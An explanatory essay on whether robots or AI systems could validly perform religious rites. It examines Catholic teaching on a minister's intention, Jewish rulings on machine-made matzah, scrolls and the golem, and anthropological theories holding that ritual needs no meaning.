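By Aquinas's reasoning, even a machine with a will would ordinarily lack the capacity to administer sacraments. He thought that angels surpass humans in intellect, but that administering sacraments belongs to humans, because the power of the sacraments flows from Christ's suffering as a man, and humans share that nature with him. God could still give the power to an angel. If a good angel performed a sacramental rite, Aquinas thought that people should treat it as valid, since it would evidently be God's will. A demon's rite would be invalid, because demons are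 lying spirits. However intelligent a machine was, it would need God to make an exception, and it is difficult to see what would make such an exception evident.

### The distracted priest

Aquinas did not think that a priest's wandering mind invalidated the sacrament. If a priest goes to the font intending to baptise and then starts thinking about something else, the original intention is enough. Nobody can fully control their attention, so a stricter rule would be impossible to follow.

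Later theologians divided intentions more finely. Mirus's *On the Intention Required in the Minister of the Sacraments* translates discussions by Billot and J. M. Hervé and adds a paper by William Marshner. A priest has an actual intention if he consciously wills the baptism as he performs it. He has a virtual intention if he decided earlier and that decision still directs what he does, although he is no longer thinking about it. A habitual intention is one that he formed and never withdrew, but that no longer influences what he does. Hervé's examples are a minister who is drunk or hypnotised, and Pohle and Preuss imagine a priest who baptises while sleepwalking. Aquinas called the distracted priest's intention "habitual", but he meant what later writers call virtual. An interpretative intention is one that the minister never had but would have had if he had thought about it.

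An actual or virtual intention is enough to make a sacrament valid, but a habitual or interpretive intention is not. In an early case from the mid-third century, Pope Cornelius reported that Novatian, a rival claimant to the papacy, had brought three provincial bishops to Rome, made them drunk and forced them to consecrate him as a bishop. Cornelius considered the consecration worthless.

Virtual intention is close to a functional account of intention. A priest whose mind has wandered still has a valid intention because his earlier decision guides his actions, not because of anything he is experiencing. A lack of awareness during the rite would therefore not by itself disqualify a machine. But a virtual intention has to begin as an actual one. A robot may resemble the distracted priest during the rite by holding a goal that guides its actions until the end, but the priest also made a decision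 beforehand. If the robot never willed anything, it looks more like the sleepwalker, who also makes the right movements.

### Catharinus and the secret refusal

In 1547, the Council of Trent condemned anyone who denied that ministers must intend at least to do what the Church does. It did not define the intention further. Ambrosius Catharinus, an Italian Dominican, argued in a 1552 book that a minister has enough intention if he performs the outward rite freely and seriously, even if he inwardly refuses to confer the sacrament.

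His view is attractive because nobody can see into a priest's mind. If a secret refusal invalidated a baptism, nobody could be certain that their own was valid. Nor could anyone be certain that a priest was validly ordained, since his bishop might have secretly refused to ordain him.

Marshner supports this argument with the analogy of a footballer who plays a whole match flawlessly and then announces that he secretly intended not to play. This is incoherent, because he ran, passed and tackled on purpose, and that is what playing football is. Similarly, a priest who deliberately does everything the Church does at a baptism seems to have no coherent way to deny that he intended it.

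Marshner nonetheless rejects the conclusion. Football consists entirely of visible actions, but a sacrament is also supposed to have an invisible effect. A minister can perform the visible part while intending that the effect not occur. Billot compared a minister who has only the outward intention to an actor, except that the actor lets everyone know he is acting. The Council of Florence listed matter, form and intention as three separate requirements, and the third would be redundant if correct performance always supplied it. In 1690, Pope Alexander VIII condemned the claim that a baptism is valid when the minister observes the whole rite but resolves in his heart not to intend what the Church does. No pope has condemned Catharinus by name, and Hervé lists the theologian Edward Schillebeeckx among Catharinus's modern defenders, but most theologians require an inner intention.

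Billot answered the worry about certainty by arguing that people nearly always intend what they outwardly do, and that a priest has nothing to gain by faking a baptism. This gives the faithful what he called moral certitude, the kind people rely on in marriages and contracts.

Marshner's position lies between the two. He thinks that the minister must intend to perform the rite and must not also intend that it fail. The minister need not intend to confer grace, which an unbeliever could hardly do. A robot seems to meet the second condition, since it has no wish for a baptism to fail. But it must also intend to perform the rite, and Marshner infers that intention from correct performance only when the minister is "awake and sane". A robot's performance does not support the same inference, because the robot would perform equally well whether or not it intended anything.

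### What the rite shows

The Church usually has to judge intention from the outside. Leo XIII, in *Apostolicæ Curæ* (1896), gave the best-known statement of this practice.

Explaining why he considered Anglican ordinations invalid, Pope Leo wrote that the Church must judge a minister's intention as far as it appears outwardly, but does not judge it as something internal. If someone uses the right matter and form correctly and seriously, the Church presumes that he intended to do what the Church does. The English reformers had changed the form of ordination, and Leo took this as evidence that they intended to reject what the Church does. Catholic theologians who agreed with his verdict still disagreed about exactly which defect of intention he had found, according to an encyclopedia article, *Apostolicae Curae*.

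Leo's rule uses outward evidence to answer a subjective question, although it may look like an objective test. Presuming intention is sensible because a person who carefully performs a baptism almost always means to. There is no comparable reason to presume an intention behind words from a loudspeaker.

The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith wrote in paragraph 18 of its 2024 note that the minister's intention makes the sacrament "a truly human act, removed from any automatism". The note concerns human ministers who alter the rites, not AI, but this statement is hard to reconcile with a sacrament performed automatically. Paragraph 19 describes intention as the sacrament's interior and subjective element, which by its nature tends to show itself in observance of the rite.

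The Dicastery added in a footnote that the outward rite can mislead. Mormons baptise with water and name the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, but the Catholic Church treats their baptism as invalid because they understand the three so differently that their ministers intend something else. An atheist can baptise validly because he can defer to the Church's practice, while a devout Mormon means to follow that of his own community. Carragher (2008), in *Intention of the Minister as Substantive Element of Baptism*, similarly says that heretics can have a sufficient intention if their prevailing intention is to do what the true Church does. An AI system could easily represent the instruction "do what the Catholic Church does", but it would be harder for it to have the will that intention requires.

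### A robot at the bedside

Suppose a newborn is dying in a hospital, the parents want a baptism, and no priest can arrive in time. A nurse presses a button, a robot arm pours water over the child's head, and a loudspeaker plays the baptismal formula.

If the robot is the minister, the baptism is invalid. *What role might artificial intelligence play in catechesis* (2024), an OSV News column in Catholic Review, considers almost exactly this case and reaches the same answer, mainly because a machine lacks the immortal soul that only God can create. It also says that AI can essentially only repeat what people have told it, which describes present systems poorly, but the argument does not depend on this claim. Pohle and Preuss require a minister to be a living human with full use of reason. A robot is not a living human, even if a later model has full use of reason. If the matter of a sacrament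 is a human action, as the Dicastery holds, the robot's pouring may not count as the matter either.

The case for validity is much stronger if the nurse is the minister and the robot is her instrument. She intends this child's baptism as she presses the button, and if an alarm distracts her a second later, her virtual intention is enough. The arm moves only because she sets it in motion, which fits Aquinas's description of an inanimate instrument. Contract lawyers also argue over whether software is a tool or an agent, but this arm is clearly a tool because it makes no choices.

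The water probably raises no difficulty. *The water was poured by one person*, a page on the traditionalist Catholic site The WM Review, collects older authorities' requirements. One of them, Nicholas Halligan, accepted a baptism in which someone else pours the water, as long as the minister directs it onto the person with his hand or "some other instrument". A robot arm under the nurse's control seems to count as such an instrument.

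The words are the hardest requirement to meet, because the same person must wash and speak. Aquinas imagined a dying child with two people present, one mute and the other without hands. He concluded that they could not share the baptism, because the person saying "I baptise you" would not be the one washing. In 1916, a Vatican congregation judged a baptism invalid because the minister had only spoken the words and the bride had then submerged herself. Henry Davis, a Jesuit moral theologian, allowed two people to divide the rite in extreme necessity, but only if someone repeated it conditionally afterwards, so he too thought its validity doubtful.

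If the nurse says the formula herself while the arm pours, one person is doing both, and there is a good case that the baptism is valid. If a loudspeaker plays a priest's recorded voice, the person who spoke is not the person washing. If the voice is synthetic, nobody has spoken, unless the nurse speaks through the device. A defender of the baptism could compare her to a mute woman using a speech device, which the mute man in Aquinas's example did not have. *Invalid baptismal formulas*, a critique of the Vatican's 2020 ruling against "We baptise you", gives this defence some support. It interprets Aquinas as treating the formulas as acts of communication that rest on the minister's intention, and people can communicate through machines. However, the older manuals require the minister to pronounce the words, which counts against the defence. Hervé advised always taking the safer course where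 validity is in doubt, and here the nurse can usually pour the water and say the formula herself.

The nurse's position is weaker if more of the act is automated. Suppose she sets the robot in the evening to baptise the child if the heart monitor shows a crisis, and she is asleep when it does so. Her decision still causes the water to fall, which resembles a virtual intention. But Billot says that nobody counts a sleeping person as a valid minister, and Pohle and Preuss reject the intention of a man who carries out while drunk what he planned while sober. These examples concern people acting with their own bodies rather than through a machine, so they do not quite settle the matter, but the same reasoning seems to apply to the robot.

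Suppose instead that she lets the robot decide which infants on the ward to baptise. Hervé requires an intention directed at a definite person or thing. A priest with eleven hosts in front of him who means to consecrate ten, without deciding which ten, consecrates none. A general intention to baptise whoever needs it would not cover a particular child, although in Islamic law a donor's general intention can cover a payment of zakat to someone she has never heard of.

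Catharinus's view would protect the baptism if the nurse secretly refused to intend it, but it would not repair a defect in who says the words. Catharinus required the minister to act freely and seriously, and as Billot explained, the "external" intention is still an inner act of will, the will to behave outwardly as a serious minister. So it is not enough that the robot performs the rite without any sign of a joke. Some of Catharinus's followers in Paris added that the rite must look like a sacrament to those watching, given the place, the time and the state of the minister. This brings the doctrine closer to an objective test, but onlookers at the bedside would probably see a nurse baptising with a machine.

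The robot could baptise by itself only if no intention were necessary, a view that Pohle and Preuss attribute to Luther. They thought the view led to absurd results. A mother who named the Trinity while bathing her baby would baptise the child, and a priest who read the words of consecration aloud from the Bible would consecrate any loaf nearby.

### Robot priests

The nurse can baptise because an emergency baptism does not need a priest. The Eucharist and confession do, so if she pressed a button to start either one, the sacrament would be invalid, whatever she intended. A robot could not take the priest's place, because ordination requires baptism and only a human can be baptised. In marriage, the couple are the ministers and need no ordination, but they must give their own consent, as they must in civil law.

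Catholics believe that ordination permanently changes a man so that he can act *in persona Christi*, in the person of Christ. At the consecration he speaks Christ's words in the first person. In confession he also has to decide whether to absolve the penitent, and Pohle and Preuss point out that he cannot do this without some intention.

Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian at Villanova University, asked in an interview with Vox whether ordination really changes a priest's being, and said that AI challenges Catholicism to move toward a "post-human priesthood". She also saw practical advantages in robot priests, since a robot could not commit sexual abuse and would not have to be male.

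The National Catholic Register's *In Robota Christi* collected replies from Catholics who thought the idea impossible. Sister Mary Christa Nutt said that robots lack the intellect and will needed to cooperate with grace. Father John Kartje, a seminary rector with a background in physics, said that a robot cannot encounter God or act on its own free will. Kevin Miller, a theologian at Franciscan University of Steubenville, argued that God the Son became human to save humans, and that the sacraments belong to the same plan, so no other created being can give or receive them. Pulis (2021), in *An Embodied vs a Silicon-based Priesthood*, drew on the Second Vatican Council's teaching that ordination conforms a priest to Christ, and asked how an unconscious being could act in Christ's person.

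Nutt, Kartje and Pulis rely at least partly on claims about what machines lack, which someone could dispute if they thought a future machine had a will or consciousness. Miller's argument would still hold for such a machine, much as Aquinas's argument holds even though angels are intelligent. These replies are unlikely to persuade Delio, since they assume the account of priesthood that she wants the Church to rethink. But they do show that the Church could not have robot priests without changing its doctrine, however good the robots became.

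Chatbots have already raised this question in practice. In April 2024, the apostolate Catholic Answers launched "Father Justin", a chatbot in the character of a priest, and removed the title "Father" a day later after a backlash. The Catholic Review column says that a confession to such a program is invalid even if it generates the words of absolution. Kathpress' *Deutsche Bischöfe schließen KI-Beichte aus* reported that in September 2026 the German bishops ruled out sacraments by AI. Cardinal Reinhard Marx said that a sacrament can take place only between humans.

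The Austrian bishops adopted a broader rule that November, reported in Kathpress' *Pfarrgemeinderatswahlen, KI-Regeln, Lebensschutz, Familien, Klimaschutz, Personalia*. AI may only support the celebration of sacraments and may not replace rituals or pastoral conversations. The rule governs what Catholics may do, not what is valid, but it draws a similar line. An arm that pours water while the nurse says the words could count as support, but a machine that baptised while she slept would replace her.

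## How does Jewish law get intention into something a machine made?

Much of the Jewish debate about machines concerns objects that people make now and use later, whereas a baptism performed by a robot needs someone's intention as the water is poured. On the first night of Passover, Jews must eat matzah, unleavened bread, at a ritual meal called the Seder. A baker may have made the bread weeks earlier, but he must have made it for the sake of the commandment. This requirement is called lishmah, Hebrew for "for its own sake". It also applies to the fringes that Jews tie to four-cornered garments and to the get, the document with which a husband divorces his wife, which the scribe must write for that particular woman.

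Kavanah, by contrast, is the intention or attention with which a person performs a commandment, such as eating the matzah. The Shulchan Aruch, the sixteenth-century code that most Orthodox Jews follow, rules that commandments require kavanah. But it also rules that a man whom robbers force to eat matzah at the Seder has fulfilled his duty, which commentators explain by saying that his body benefits from the food whether he means it to or not. If the baker did not make the matzah lishmah, however, eating it does not fulfill the duty, even if the person eats it willingly.

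The rules on making matzah leave more room for machines than the rules on prayer or baptism do. The machine only has to make the matzah, which a person then eats, and a person may be able to supply the intention required for making it.

The intention requirement for matzah rests on a verse in Exodus that tells the Israelites to watch, or guard, the matzot. The Jewish Link traces how rabbis have interpreted it. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, found two duties in the verse: to keep the dough from rising and to make it for the sake of the commandment. Hai Gaon, who led a Babylonian academy until 1038, accepted matzah that a non-Jew had baked, as long as a Jew made sure no leaven got in. The Shulchan Aruch sided with Rashi, and bakers of Seder matzah now say aloud that they are working for the sake of the commandment. Rabbis would have had much less reason to argue about machines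 if the Shulchan Aruch had sided with Hai Gaon.

### Who can work lishmah

The Shulchan Aruch disqualifies the deaf-mute, the mentally incompetent and the minor from making Seder matzah. The rabbis of the Talmud held that all three lack da'at, roughly the understanding a person needs to know what he is doing and to mean it. A young child can knead dough, but on this view he cannot reliably keep in mind that it is for a commandment. Rabbi Tzvi Einstadter writes in *Making Machine-Matzah Lishma* that a machine also lacks da'at, which is why authorities have discussed it under the same rule.

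The rabbis included the deaf-mute because they thought someone who had never heard or spoken could not develop normal intelligence. Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, notes that authorities have debated since the nineteenth century whether this classification still applies, since deaf people now have access to modern teaching and are clearly intelligent. The classification therefore depends at least partly on evidence about what someone understands, so new evidence could in principle change how a machine is classified too.

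But da'at would not be enough. A non-Jewish adult has it, and on the prevailing view he still cannot bake Seder matzah lishmah, because the commandment does not apply to him. This objection concerns capacity rather than understanding, so it would also apply to a machine that understood everything about Passover.

### An adult standing over a child

A competent adult can sometimes make up for what a child lacks by standing over him and directing him. Einstadter's example is halitzah, a ceremony in which a childless widow removes her brother-in-law's shoe and so becomes free to marry someone else. Halitzah requires intention, and a minor can take part if an adult stands over him, but he cannot write a get even with an adult there. The Rosh, a German authority who moved to Spain and died in 1327, explained that removing a shoe takes only a moment, so the child can keep the purpose in mind, while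 writing a get takes long enough that his attention will wander.

On this explanation, the adult prompts the child to have the intention briefly, rather than having it in the child's place. Prompting would not help a machine that has no mind.

Rabbi Tzvi Pesach Frank, a chief rabbi of Jerusalem in the twentieth century, thought a machine's lack of a mind was an advantage. According to Peninei Halakha's *The Fitness of Handmade and Machine-Made Matza for the Mitzva*, he argued that a supervising Jew cannot supply the intention for children or gentiles while they knead, because they are intelligent. A machine has no intelligence, so the intention of the Jew who operates it is effective. This is hard to reconcile with the Rosh, who allowed a supervised child to make matzah.

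Oddly, Frank's argument also implies that the more a machine understands, the less able its operator is to intend on its behalf. If an AI agent ran a bakery and really understood its work, it would be in the same position as the gentile baker, too intelligent to count as a tool but not qualified to bake lishmah itself.

### The dispute over machine matzah

Frank was defending machines that rabbis had been arguing about for generations. Jewish Action's *The Machine Matzah Controversy* says that Isaac Singer invented the first matzah machine in France in 1838. The controversy began in 1859, when Rabbi Shlomo Kluger of Brody, in Galicia, opposed the machine. Rabbi Yosef Shaul Nathanson of Lemberg defended it, and each side published a collection of rulings.

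Many early objections did not concern intention. Kluger's side worried that scraps of dough would stick in the machinery and rise. Cutting round matzot also left trimmings that might rise before they were mixed back in, so the machine's defenders agreed to make the matzot square. Some opponents feared that one innovation would lead to others.

Kluger also argued that the machines would take work from poor people who relied on baking matzah to pay for Passover. Grossman cites a contemporary who had heard that this was Kluger's main concern. Nathanson mocked the argument by asking why Kluger did not also ban the printing press, which had put many labourers out of work and which Kluger had perhaps used to print his own books. Another defender of the machines pointed out that cheaper matzah would help the poor who had to buy it.

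The objection about intention lasted longer. Defenders answered that a machine is a tool like a rolling pin, so only its Jewish operator needs the right intention. But a rolling pin moves only while someone pushes it, and opponents preferred to compare the machine to a water-powered slaughtering knife. Under the Talmud's rule, a person who sets such a knife in motion performs only the slaughter done by his immediate force. The water does any later killing, which is invalid because slaughter requires a human act. By the same reasoning, the person who presses the button makes only the first matzah, and the machine makes the rest.

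### Four arguments for the machine

Rabbi Avraham Teomim, a Galician authority, observed that the verse about matzah uses a word for guarding, not making. He held that where the Torah uses a word for making, a person must do the work himself. For matzah, it is enough that adult Jews control the machinery and designate its output for the commandment. But an overseer could just as easily designate dough that a child had kneaded, so if designation were sufficient, it would be hard to explain why the Shulchan Aruch disqualifies the child.

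Rabbi Avraham Yeshayah Karelitz, known as the Chazon Ish, asked why the Rosh let a supervised child make matzah but not write a get, even though making matzah, from kneading to baking, takes a long time. The Chazon Ish concluded that only the start of matzah-making has to be lishmah, and that the rest then counts as lishmah by default, much like a Catholic priest's virtual intention. Some groups in Israel follow this view by mixing the flour and water themselves and leaving the rest to a machine.

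In the Talmud, the default applies to sacrifices, because the animal is already set apart for its offering, but not to a get, because nobody presumes that a wife is about to be divorced. Dough that someone has begun to knead for the Seder seems closer to the sacrifice. But Einstadter reports that the Chatam Sofer, a leading Hungarian rabbi who died in 1839, wanted to extend the default even to a get. If it does extend that far, it is unclear why a supervised child could not write one.

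Rabbi Refael of Volozhin argued from the laws of the Sabbath. Someone who pours wheat into a wind- or water-powered mill on the Sabbath violates the ban on grinding, because people normally grind that way and the whole process is credited to the person who started it. He reasoned that putting ingredients into a matzah machine should work similarly. A critic replied that the Sabbath is a special case, because the Torah there forbids purposeful work, and a person can accomplish his purpose without doing everything by hand. Refael thought the exception was the law of damages, which requires a more direct act, and that whatever counts as a person's act on the Sabbath counts as his act elsewhere. He would have to treat slaughter as another exception to explain the water-powered knife. That is defensible, because slaughter specifically requires human force, but each exception makes his general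 rule less convincing.

Rabbi Malkiel Tannenbaum of Łomża read the verse even more literally. It requires people to guard the dough for the sake of the commandment, so he reasoned that they can guard it lishmah while the machine kneads and bakes. The Chatam Sofer had already asked why, if guarding is enough, a child could not knead while adults watched. He answered that a guard must be in control, and if the kneading stops even briefly, the dough begins to rise before the guard can act. Einstadter suggests that someone watching a machine may be better able to prevent this, because he can repair the machine at once or take over the kneading.

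A passage in the Talmud also says that a person cannot guard what is in someone else's hand. Einstadter replies that this refers to another person, who controls the object he holds, whereas a machine is controlled by people. He finds it harder to answer an objection based on Rashi's comment elsewhere that guarding the matzah means kneading it lishmah, because the kneading itself keeps the dough from rising. A later code, the Shulchan Aruch HaRav, accordingly rules that watching is not enough.

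All four arguments support a factory where a Jewish worker presses a button with the right intention, but they would lead to different results for a bakery run by an AI agent. Suppose the agent notices at night that orders have risen and starts another batch without asking anyone. Nobody has begun that batch lishmah, so there is no initial intention to continue by default, as the Chazon Ish's argument requires. Refael could not credit anyone with the process unless installing the agent months earlier counts as starting it. Teomim's overseer could still designate the batch, and Tannenbaum's guards could still watch it, as long as they were awake at the time.

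Peninei Halakha raises a milder form of this concern about ordinary factories. Modern machines run at the touch of a button and need less human input than older ones, so it is more doubtful that anyone did a specific act for the commandment. It still permits machine matzah at the Seder, and says most authorities do too, but it recommends handmade matzah for the portions that fulfil the commandment. Most Hasidic authorities reject the machines. Rabbi Ovadia Yosef, a Sephardic chief rabbi of Israel, allowed machine matzah for the Seder only in cases of great need. Rabbi Meir Simcha of Dvinsk preferred machine matzah because he thought it was less likely to rise. In factories supervised by the Orthodox Union, an American certifier, an observant Jew starts the baking by declaring its purpose.

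### Fringes and scrolls

Machine-spun fringes are harder to justify than machine matzah because the Torah does say to "make" them. Frank thought Teomim's argument covered fringes too, but another authority, the Eretz Tzvi, objected for this reason. There is also no commandment to guard the wool, so Tannenbaum's argument doesn't apply.

Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Tallit's Corners* asks whether human force must spin the threads, and whether the spinning must be lishmah (for the sake of the commandment) throughout or only at the start. Pressing a button only closes a circuit, so even if the first turn of the spindle counts as the person's act, the later turns do not. The Minchat Yitzchak, a strict twentieth-century authority, required both human force and continuous intention, so he accepted only handmade fringes. Rav Kook, the Chazon Ish and Frank required neither. The Tzitz Eliezer preferred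 handmade fringes but thought that people who used machine-made ones had authorities to rely on.

Torah scrolls are an even harder case, because the scribe must have particular intention when he writes the names of God. In a 2014 art installation in Berlin, a robot wrote out a Torah scroll with a pen. Reuven Yaacobov, a rabbi and scribe, explained in TIME that a synagogue could not use the scroll, because a scribe has to write with a goose feather on parchment, fill the process with meaning and pray as he works.

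Rabbi Menachem Perel heads the Zomet Institute, an Israeli body that develops technology for religious observance. In The Jewish Press (2020), he argued that a robot-written scroll is valid if a God-fearing scribe operates the robot and writes the divine names himself. World Israel News adds that the scribe would type each letter and the robot would form it. Perel cited machine-made matzah and fringes as precedents, but said that the leading authorities would have to approve the idea before anyone acted on it.

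In *Human Involvement in Writing Sacred Texts*, a rabbi at Rabbi Amram Fried's Beit Horaah, an office that answers questions of Jewish law, considered almost the reverse case, in which a Jew holds the quill while a machine moves his hand. The rabbi ruled that the writing is the machine's act, since the man merely held the quill. Perel's scribe does more, because he chooses each letter and can intend it as he types. But if the act belongs to whatever moves the pen, the writing of Perel's scroll is also the machine's act. A scribe who only told an AI system to write the book of Genesis would not even have an intention for each letter.

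### Agents, elephants and monkeys

Jewish law can also attribute one person's act to another person through shlichut, or agency. The Talmud states that a person's agent is like himself. It derives this from the Passover lamb, which the whole community of Israel is supposed to slaughter although only one person does the slaughtering. A man can betroth a wife or deliver a get through an agent.

However, the agent must be competent. Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, sets out who can serve. Deaf-mutes, mentally incompetent people and minors can neither be agents nor appoint them, because they lack understanding. For tithes, the Talmud also requires the agent to be a party to the covenant, meaning a Jew, because separating tithes is a duty of Jewish farmers. A gentile can often act for a Jew in business but cannot fulfil a commandment for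 him. Hanafi jurists, by contrast, let a non-Muslim deliver zakat.

Carrying something is different from acting as an agent. Jews may walk only a limited distance on the Sabbath, but can extend it by placing food at a chosen spot beforehand. Under a Talmudic rule, sending the food with an elephant or a monkey does not work unless the sender watches the animal go and has asked another person to receive the food and complete the act. Later authorities called steps like this "the act of a monkey", and let a husband send a get by courier to a town where a qualified agent would deliver it to his wife.

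Nevins infers that a machine can carry out the middle of a ritual act if qualified people begin and complete it. A delivery robot can therefore carry a get across the city, but it cannot be the agent who divorces the wife with it. US statutes let an electronic agent form a contract by attributing its actions to a person rather than treating it as a competent person.

### Could a robot perform a commandment?

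Nevins wrote his responsum, a formal answer to a question of Jewish law, for the Conservative movement's Committee on Jewish Law and Standards, which approved it 18–0 in June 2019. Its third question is whether a robot might perform a commandment, and whether anyone could treat an artificial agent as a person or as a Jew. Nevins answers that robots may help people perform commandments, for example by bringing a prayer book or shawl to someone who cannot move. He says that robots may follow commands but do not thereby become human, much less members of the covenant.

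He applies the same rule to social commandments such as visiting the sick and supporting the poor, where a machine may assist but a human must begin and complete the act. The donor whose AI agent picks a family each month and sends it money might not meet this rule. She begins the gift, but no human completes it unless she or the charity approves the transfer.

Nevins argues partly that machines lack the distinctively human capacities needed to fulfil a commandment, "such as compassion, gratitude, wonder, and reverence". This seems too demanding as a test of validity, because plenty of people fulfil commandments without much wonder, and the man whom robbers force to eat matzah presumably feels no gratitude. Nevins himself warns that any ability proposed as essential to personhood will exclude some humans, but he replies that those humans still belong to a class of beings who have such abilities.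 That makes membership of the class decisive, and a machine would remain outside it whatever it could do.

Some of his description is also out of date. In a passage reprinted in Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025), he writes that machines cannot set independent goals or refuse orders within their operating parameters. AI systems now routinely refuse requests, and AI agents choose many of their own intermediate goals. This matters less to his ruling on commandments than to his account of responsibility, because a gentile can also refuse orders but still cannot fulfil a commandment for a Jew.

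More recent Jewish writers have mostly classed AI as a tool. Gil Student (2026), in *The AI Age Is Today's Iron Age*, argues that whether AI is conscious is irrelevant because humans made it and control it. Rabbi Michael Abraham, in *Robots, the Near Future, and Jewish Law*, answered a question about humanoid robots by saying they have the status of machines. Rabbi Mois Navon, a former chip engineer who heads a centre for AI ethics at Bar-Ilan University, told ynet in *אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי* (2026) that an AI model has a functional psychology but no subjective experience. He said it can answer questions of Jewish law very well without understanding them.

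If AI is a tool, its operator's intention can apply to the objects it makes. This does not mean that people can rely on its judgement. *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026) reports that Rabbi Aharon Harel uses AI almost daily but warns against treating it as an authority on Jewish law.

### The golem and the quorum

Rabbis discussed the status of an artificial person long before computers. In the Talmud, Rava, a fourth-century sage, creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. When the man does not reply to him, Zeira tells him to return to his dust. Later tradition called such a creature a golem. Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718 and whose ancestor had supposedly made a golem, asked whether one could count towards a minyan, the quorum of ten that certain prayers require.

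Whether someone counts toward the quorum is mainly a question of capacity. The Shulchan Aruch counts a man who is asleep, so a member does not need to intend anything at that moment, though he does have to be the right kind of being.

Ashkenazi considered an argument that a golem might count toward a quorum. The Talmud says that whoever raises an orphan is like the child's parent, so perhaps the handiwork of righteous Jews counts as their offspring, and therefore as Jewish. He rejected this because, he reasoned, Zeira would not have destroyed a creature that could complete a quorum. Rabbi Haim Yosef David Azulai later suggested that Zeira may have thought the golem dangerous, and so could have destroyed it even if it counted. That possibility makes Ashkenazi's inference weak. The inference also leaves unclear whether he excluded the golem for not being Jewish or for not being human.

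His son, Rabbi Jacob Emden, gave a clearer reason. A deaf-mute does not count towards the quorum although he has some understanding, so the golem, which had none, could not count either. Emden thought it followed gestures as a trained dog does, and called it a beast in human form. He took its silence as evidence that it did not understand. Chatbots now reply to almost anything, so that evidence does not apply to them, but Navon would say that they do not understand either.

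Rabbi Gershon Henoch Leiner of Radzyn, a nineteenth-century Hasidic leader, took the strongest opposing view. He thought that Rava's creature fell short because Rava had not reached perfect righteousness, and that a perfectly righteous person could make a complete human being, who would count towards the quorum and "for all matters". Leiner was discussing creation through holy names, so his view does not automatically extend to engineered machines, but he did not think that artificial origin in itself disqualified a being. *Artificial Intelligence and Jewish Thought* (2024) similarly argues that Jewish sources allow people to think of an AI as a person if they choose to.

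Rabbi Tzadok of Lublin, Leiner's contemporary, disagreed, even if the golem was assumed to be human and Jewish. He argued that God gave the commandments to the children of Israel, and that these commandments do not apply to a creature without a living soul or a share in the world to come. Because a golem is not obligated to pray, it cannot count toward the quorum, however well it speaks.

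## Are there rites that work whether or not anyone means them?

Muslim, Catholic and Jewish authorities disagree about whose intention a rite needs, but nearly all of them require someone's intention for their central rites. Some scholars of ritual doubt that ritual in general requires intention. They think people who perform a rite are mainly following rules, and that what they have in mind makes little difference to what they have done. If that is true of a living tradition, a machine that follows the rules might be able to perform its rites.

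### Rules without meaning

Frits Staal, a Dutch philosopher and Sanskrit scholar, made the boldest claim of this kind. In 1975 he filmed Nambudiri Brahmins in Kerala performing the Agnicayana, a twelve-day Vedic ritual in which priests build a fire altar and make offerings to Agni, the god of fire. Staal asked Brahmin ritualists why they perform such rites. Indica Today reports that some called it a duty, and others said it was good for society or led to immortality. The most common answer was that it was their tradition. Staal concluded that what matters in a ritual is what people do, whatever they think or believe.

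Staal went on to call ritual meaningless. Snodgrass (1998), in *Language, Rules and Ritual*, explains that he meant the verses have no connection with the actions they accompany, and that neither refers to anything or serves any purpose beyond itself. Staal knew that the hymns make sense as Sanskrit, since he spent 420 pages of his book translating them, but he held that the priests do not chant them in order to say anything. Rules determine the sequence and let priests repeat one part or embed it in another, much as a grammar does with clauses. Staal thought that priests had invented the explanations later.

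*The Science of Ritual* (Staal, 1982) shows how detailed the rules of a rite can be. Before the offerings, one priest sits cross-legged, facing east, and recites eleven verses while another puts sticks on the fire. The first priest recites the opening and closing verses three times each, which makes fifteen in all. He breathes after the second line of a verse and never at the end, where he draws out a long "o" that runs into the next verse. The other priest may add a stick only at that point. Staal lists six questions that the ritual manuals answer about this rite, and none concerns what the priests should be thinking. A robot could meet every requirement except the one about who performs the rite, because the manuals assign each part to a particular priest.

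Snodgrass objects that Staal's argument is circular. Staal assumes that rituals have no meaning, so he treats any meaning someone points to as a later addition, and no evidence could count against him. Staal also relied on a single performance, which Snodgrass compares with the goma, a Japanese Buddhist fire rite that descends from the Vedic fire rite. Each action in the goma has a clear purpose, and the priest must visualize the written forms of Sanskrit syllables while performing it. A machine that only made the movements and sounds would therefore leave out part of the rite.

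The goma shows that Staal's claim does not hold for every fire ritual, but it doesn't settle whether the claim holds in Kerala. Poul Andersen, a scholar of Daoist ritual quoted in *The meaninglessness of ritual* (Jones, 2017), argues more generally that participants' interpretations affect how a ritual develops over time, even if the rules govern any one performance. Jones thinks this refines Staal's view without refuting it.

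Even if Staal is right, a machine's performance would not necessarily count. A ritual without meaning can still be intentional in Anscombe's sense. A priest who adds a stick at the long "o" can say why he did it then, even if his only answer is that the rule requires it. Staal also denies that ritual has an aim, so his theory doesn't explain what would make a ritual succeed. The people who believe that the ritual achieves something have to judge whether a performance is valid.

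Some evidence suggests that people without training in a ritual do care who performs it. In *Ritual Intuitions* (2001), Justin Barrett and Thomas Lawson asked 128 Protestant college students in North America to rate how likely various made-up rituals were to work. The students thought that having a suitable intentional agent begin the ritual mattered more than having him perform any specific action. Their judgments of invented rites are a poor guide to what Brahmin ritualists think, but they do suggest that not everyone is naturally indifferent to who performs a ritual.

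### The woman with the lamp

The anthropologists Caroline Humphrey and James Laidlaw also developed a theory of ritual that relies little on meanings. Times Higher Education's *Seen worshipping with intent* (1996) says that they travelled to Jaipur in 1985 to find out what the acts in Jain daily worship, or puja, symbolize. They concluded that people respond to rituals by giving them meanings, and do so much more in some traditions than in others.

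Laidlaw and Humphrey (2006), in *Action*, contrast ordinary action with ritual. A man who leaves a newspaper on a porch might be delivering it, donating it or throwing it away, and we need to know his intention to say which. A Jain woman who lifts an oil lamp towards a statue during a temple puja might be lighting up the statue, offering it the lamp, or expressing the idea that religious teaching is a light. Outside a ritual, her intention would determine which of these she was doing. In the puja she is performing the lamp-worship, whatever she privately takes it to be, because the ritual consists of a fixed set of acts and this is one of them.

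Laidlaw and Humphrey call such action non-intentional, which they distinguish from unintentional. The woman knows what she is doing, and her movement would not be lamp-worship if she had wandered into the temple by accident or were only playing along. She must intend to take part in the puja, but that intention does not have to specify each act. Laidlaw and Humphrey warn against describing such a worshipper as an automaton.

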